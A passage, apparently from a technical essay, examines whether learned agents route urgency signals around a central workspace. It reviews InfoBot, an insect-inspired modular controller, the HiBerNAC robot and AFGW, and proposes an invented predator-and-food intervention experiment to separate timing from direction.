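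In a T-shaped maze with a possible goal at each end of the crossbar, the agent should walk forward along the stem whichever goal it has, so the term is zero there. At the junction, the goal determines whether the agent turns left or right, so the term is 1 bit if both goals are equally likely. The agent therefore learns a default behaviour and departs from it only where the goal makes enough difference. Agents trained this way in two-room mazes solved nearly all mazes with ten small rooms, while ordinary agents solved fewer than half.

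InfoBot has one network that turns the state and the goal into a short code, and another that chooses an action from the code and the state. The goal can influence the action only through the code. The second network also receives the state directly, so it could choose to escape from a visible predator without using the code, and the agent would incur no penalty for doing so.

In the maze, the single bit at the junction determines whether the agent reaches its goal. An urgency signal may also need only one bit, so a bypass that carries very little information may still have a large effect.

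### Private inputs beside a shared command

*Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning* (Staples, 2026) describes an agent whose design is closer to a centre with possible bypasses. The agent searches a flat world for food while avoiding obstacles and a predator. A recurrent "command center" combines sensory input, a representation of heading and a memory. It outputs a 16-number command and probabilities for six modes of behaviour.

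Four local controllers (stabilize, avoid, approach and explore) receive these shared signals. Each also receives a local input, proposes an action and gives it a priority. An arbiter turns the priorities into weights with a softmax, and the agent's action is based on the weighted average of the proposals. This design makes each local input a possible bypass. For example, the avoid controller could raise its own priority in response to its local input and take over the agent's movements while the shared command stayed the same. Staples does not specify what each local input contains.

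In six training runs, the modular agent averaged a return of −2,799, compared with −3,778 for an ordinary recurrent network and −4,728 for a simpler network without memory. The lead over the recurrent network is only about twice its standard error, so it is suggestive but not conclusive. None of the agents was good at escaping. An agent loses 26 to 31 points for each step near the predator, so the best average return is equivalent to about 100 such steps in an episode of at most 256.

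The agent's internal signals are also ambiguous. The weights on its four controllers had an entropy of 0.046, on a scale from 0 (one controller has all the weight) to 1.39 (all four have equal weight). On average, one controller was almost completely in charge at any moment. The six modes had nearly equal probabilities, with an entropy of 1.74 out of a maximum of 1.79. Staples interprets this contrast as decisive control alongside a distributed representation of behaviour. But training directly rewarded both results, and the nearly equal probabilities may mean that the mode signal had little influence on which controller took over.

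The choice of controller could have come from the 16-number command, from the private inputs or from a fixed preference for one controller. Staples did not remove or clamp these inputs separately, so the experiment does not show which. The paper leaves "reflex pathways for predator escape" to future work.

### A robot with a reactive branch

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *HiBerNAC*, removed a fast branch from their system, which controls a simulated robot arm. A classifier gives each task a complexity score from 0 to 1. Below 0.3, the task goes to a reactive model that maps images and instructions to movements. From 0.3 up to 0.7, it goes through a memory of earlier successes, and higher scores activate the full set of planning modules. The classifier's output is a control signal because it determines whether the system uses the planner.

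One cycle of the planner takes about 1.8 seconds, and the first plan for a complex task takes about 2.5 seconds, while the reactive model takes about 10 milliseconds per step. A robot that had to wait for a new plan before pulling its hand away from something would often be too late.

Removing the reactive branch lowered success on every kind of task in the experiment.

| Task | Full system | Without the reactive branch |
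|---|---|---|
| Correcting errors | 7.5% | 6.0% |
| Unfamiliar situations | 25.5% | 21.0% |
| Combining several kinds of input | 48.5% | 38.5% |
| Long tasks, average | 75.8% | 65.0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the branch is crucial for speed in long tasks. However, the ablation measured only success, so it does not show how much time the branch saved. Removing the reactive model also damages the planned route as well as removing the bypass, because in complex tasks the reactive model carries out the movements that the planner requests. This damage could entirely account for the drop in success on long tasks.

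A better test would keep the reactive model and block only the route that lets simple tasks reach it without planning. Another way to separate the two roles would be to have the classifier send every task through the planner, which would show what the shortcut adds. Zhang and colleagues mention a comparison of fixed and learned routing but give no results.

### Control signals in AFGW

In AFGW, modules can exchange facts only through the workspace, but control signals can bypass it. Every module receives features of the question directly, and the type of question determines the receiver, so no module needs a message to trigger its answer.

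In the tests by He and Wu, each module still had access to the question when the broadcast was zeroed, which helps to explain why the model could still answer local questions. The transplant also did not change the question, so it provides no evidence that the workspace controls which module answers.

Some control depends on the workspace. The competition between packets uses both the question and part of the previous broadcast, so one message can influence which module sends the next. In four models with less training than the main ones, the source's packet received an average weight of at least 0.956 in round 2. The question alone may have produced this, since it determines which module is the source. Holding the question's features fixed in the competition while changing the previous broadcast, and then doing the reverse, would separate the two influences.

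AFGW cannot provide evidence about urgency, because it always runs four rounds for each word. It cannot answer earlier or later, so there is no reaction time to measure.

A preliminary literature search found no study that isolates a learned urgency route around a trained workspace, so for now the experiment has to be hypothetical. The search was limited, and such a study may exist, particularly in work on recurrent networks whose designers do not describe them as having a workspace.

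### A test with a predator and food

This example and its numbers are invented. An agent stands in a corridor with food to its left. In some episodes, a predator is also on the left. The agent should run right if there is a predator and walk left to the food otherwise. Its sensory modules write to a centre, and a motor module reads the centre to decide when and in which direction to move. A direct edge also runs from the threat detector to the motor module.

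The motor module follows the urgency-gating rule with a threshold of 12, and the evidence for the better direction is 1. Urgency grows by 1 per step without a threat and by 4 per step with one, so the agent starts to move at step 12 in a safe episode and at step 3 in a dangerous one.

An experimenter first records the centre and the direct edge in matching episodes with and without the predator, then carries out three interventions:

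1. Show the predator, but clamp the centre to its no-threat state. Any remaining response to the predator is the direct effect.
2. Show no predator, but put the centre into its threat state. Any response to this is the mediated effect.
3. Show the predator and cut the direct edge by giving it the value it has without a threat. This tests whether the normal response depends on that edge.

The experimenter measures the time of the first movement and its direction separately. Each arrangement of the routes produces its own pattern.

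| What the routes do | Predator, centre clamped to no threat | No predator, centre in threat state | Predator, direct edge cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre sets timing and direction | Step 12, left | Step 3, right | Step 3, right |
| Bypass sets timing, centre sets direction | Step 3, left | Step 12, right | Step 12, right |
| Bypass sets timing and direction | Step 3, right | Step 12, left | Step 12, left |
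| Either route can set both | Step 3, right | Step 3, right | Step 3, right |
| A response requires both routes | Step 12, left | Step 12, left | Step 12, left |

If the bypass sets only the timing, clamping the centre makes the agent hurry towards the predator. The direct effect on reaction time is −9 steps, which is the whole effect, while the centre mediates the whole effect on direction. The bypass disproves the claim that all information about the threat reaches the output through the centre, but the agent still needs the centre to choose where to go.

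With the centre clamped, the agent is caught because it runs the wrong way, and with the edge cut, it is caught because it leaves too late. An experimenter who recorded only survival would miss this division of work.

If the bypass sets both timing and direction, the agent has a complete escape reflex, and the centre may represent the predator without affecting the escape. If either route can set both, the max rule applies, and the experimenter has to clamp the centre and cut the bypass edge at the same time. If the agent still reacts to the predator, there must be a third route.

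### How timing and direction affect each other

Each signal can affect both outputs, so measuring the two outputs does not fully separate the signals. Suppose clamping the centre also halves the evidence for the chosen direction, from 1 to 0.5. With the predator present, the agent now moves at step 6 instead of step 3, since 0.5 × 4 × 6 = 12. This delay could suggest that the centre carried part of the urgency signal, although only the evidence has changed. The experimenter can check for this by making the food harder to see in safe episodes and measuring how much the weaker evidence delays the agent.

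A timing signal can also change the direction in which the agent moves. Suppose information about the predator takes five steps to reach the centre, but the direct edge makes the agent move at step 3. The agent goes left, towards the food. If the edge is cut, the agent does not move until step 12, by which time the centre has changed the direction to right. Cutting the edge therefore changes the direction, even though the edge carries only information about when to move. Keeping the edge intact but preventing the agent from moving before step 12 would show this, because the agent would then go right.

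The test keeps food in view so that the centre always supports moving in one direction, and a change in urgency can show up as an earlier movement. Without food, the centre's no-threat state might contain no evidence for moving in either direction. Urgency would then have nothing to multiply, and the clamp would hide the bypass.

The agent's first movement gives the cleanest measurement, because afterwards the agent sees something different from what it saw in the recorded run and the clamped centre no longer fits its situation. The experimenter should also clamp the centre to values from a second safe episode while no predator is present. If that changes the reaction time, some of the apparent effect of the threat comes from the clamp itself.

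*Dissociable Effects of Urgency and Evidence Accumulation during Reaching* shows why it is useful to measure a correction separately from the estimate behind it. In the experiment, people reached for a target and had to correct for a disturbance. Their visual corrections were temporarily larger during fast movements, but the error in their estimate of the disturbance did not depend on speed. Measuring only the correction could have suggested that speed had changed the estimate. However, the experiment did not isolate an urgency signal, because the researchers made the task more urgent by requiring faster movements.

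Even when the centre sets the direction, it may only relay a command such as "go right". Testing for integration requires a motor module with its own information, such as where the refuges are in a maze. Suppose the refuge in the current maze is north when the predator comes from the west, as it does in this run, and south when it comes from the east. In the donor maze, the predator comes from the east and the refuge is west. After the centre's content is transplanted from the donor run, a move north would mean that the motor module did not use it, a move west that the module relayed the donor's answer, and a move south that it combined the predator's position with its own map.

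The same approach would work on the insect-inspired controller, once it had learned to escape more reliably. The experimenter would hold the command and the mode probabilities at their values from a safe run, then let the predator affect only the local inputs. If the avoid controller still took over, its private input would be enough to change which controller acts. Recording the arbiter's weights as well as the movement would show whether that input changed the choice of controller or only what the avoid controller did once it was in control.
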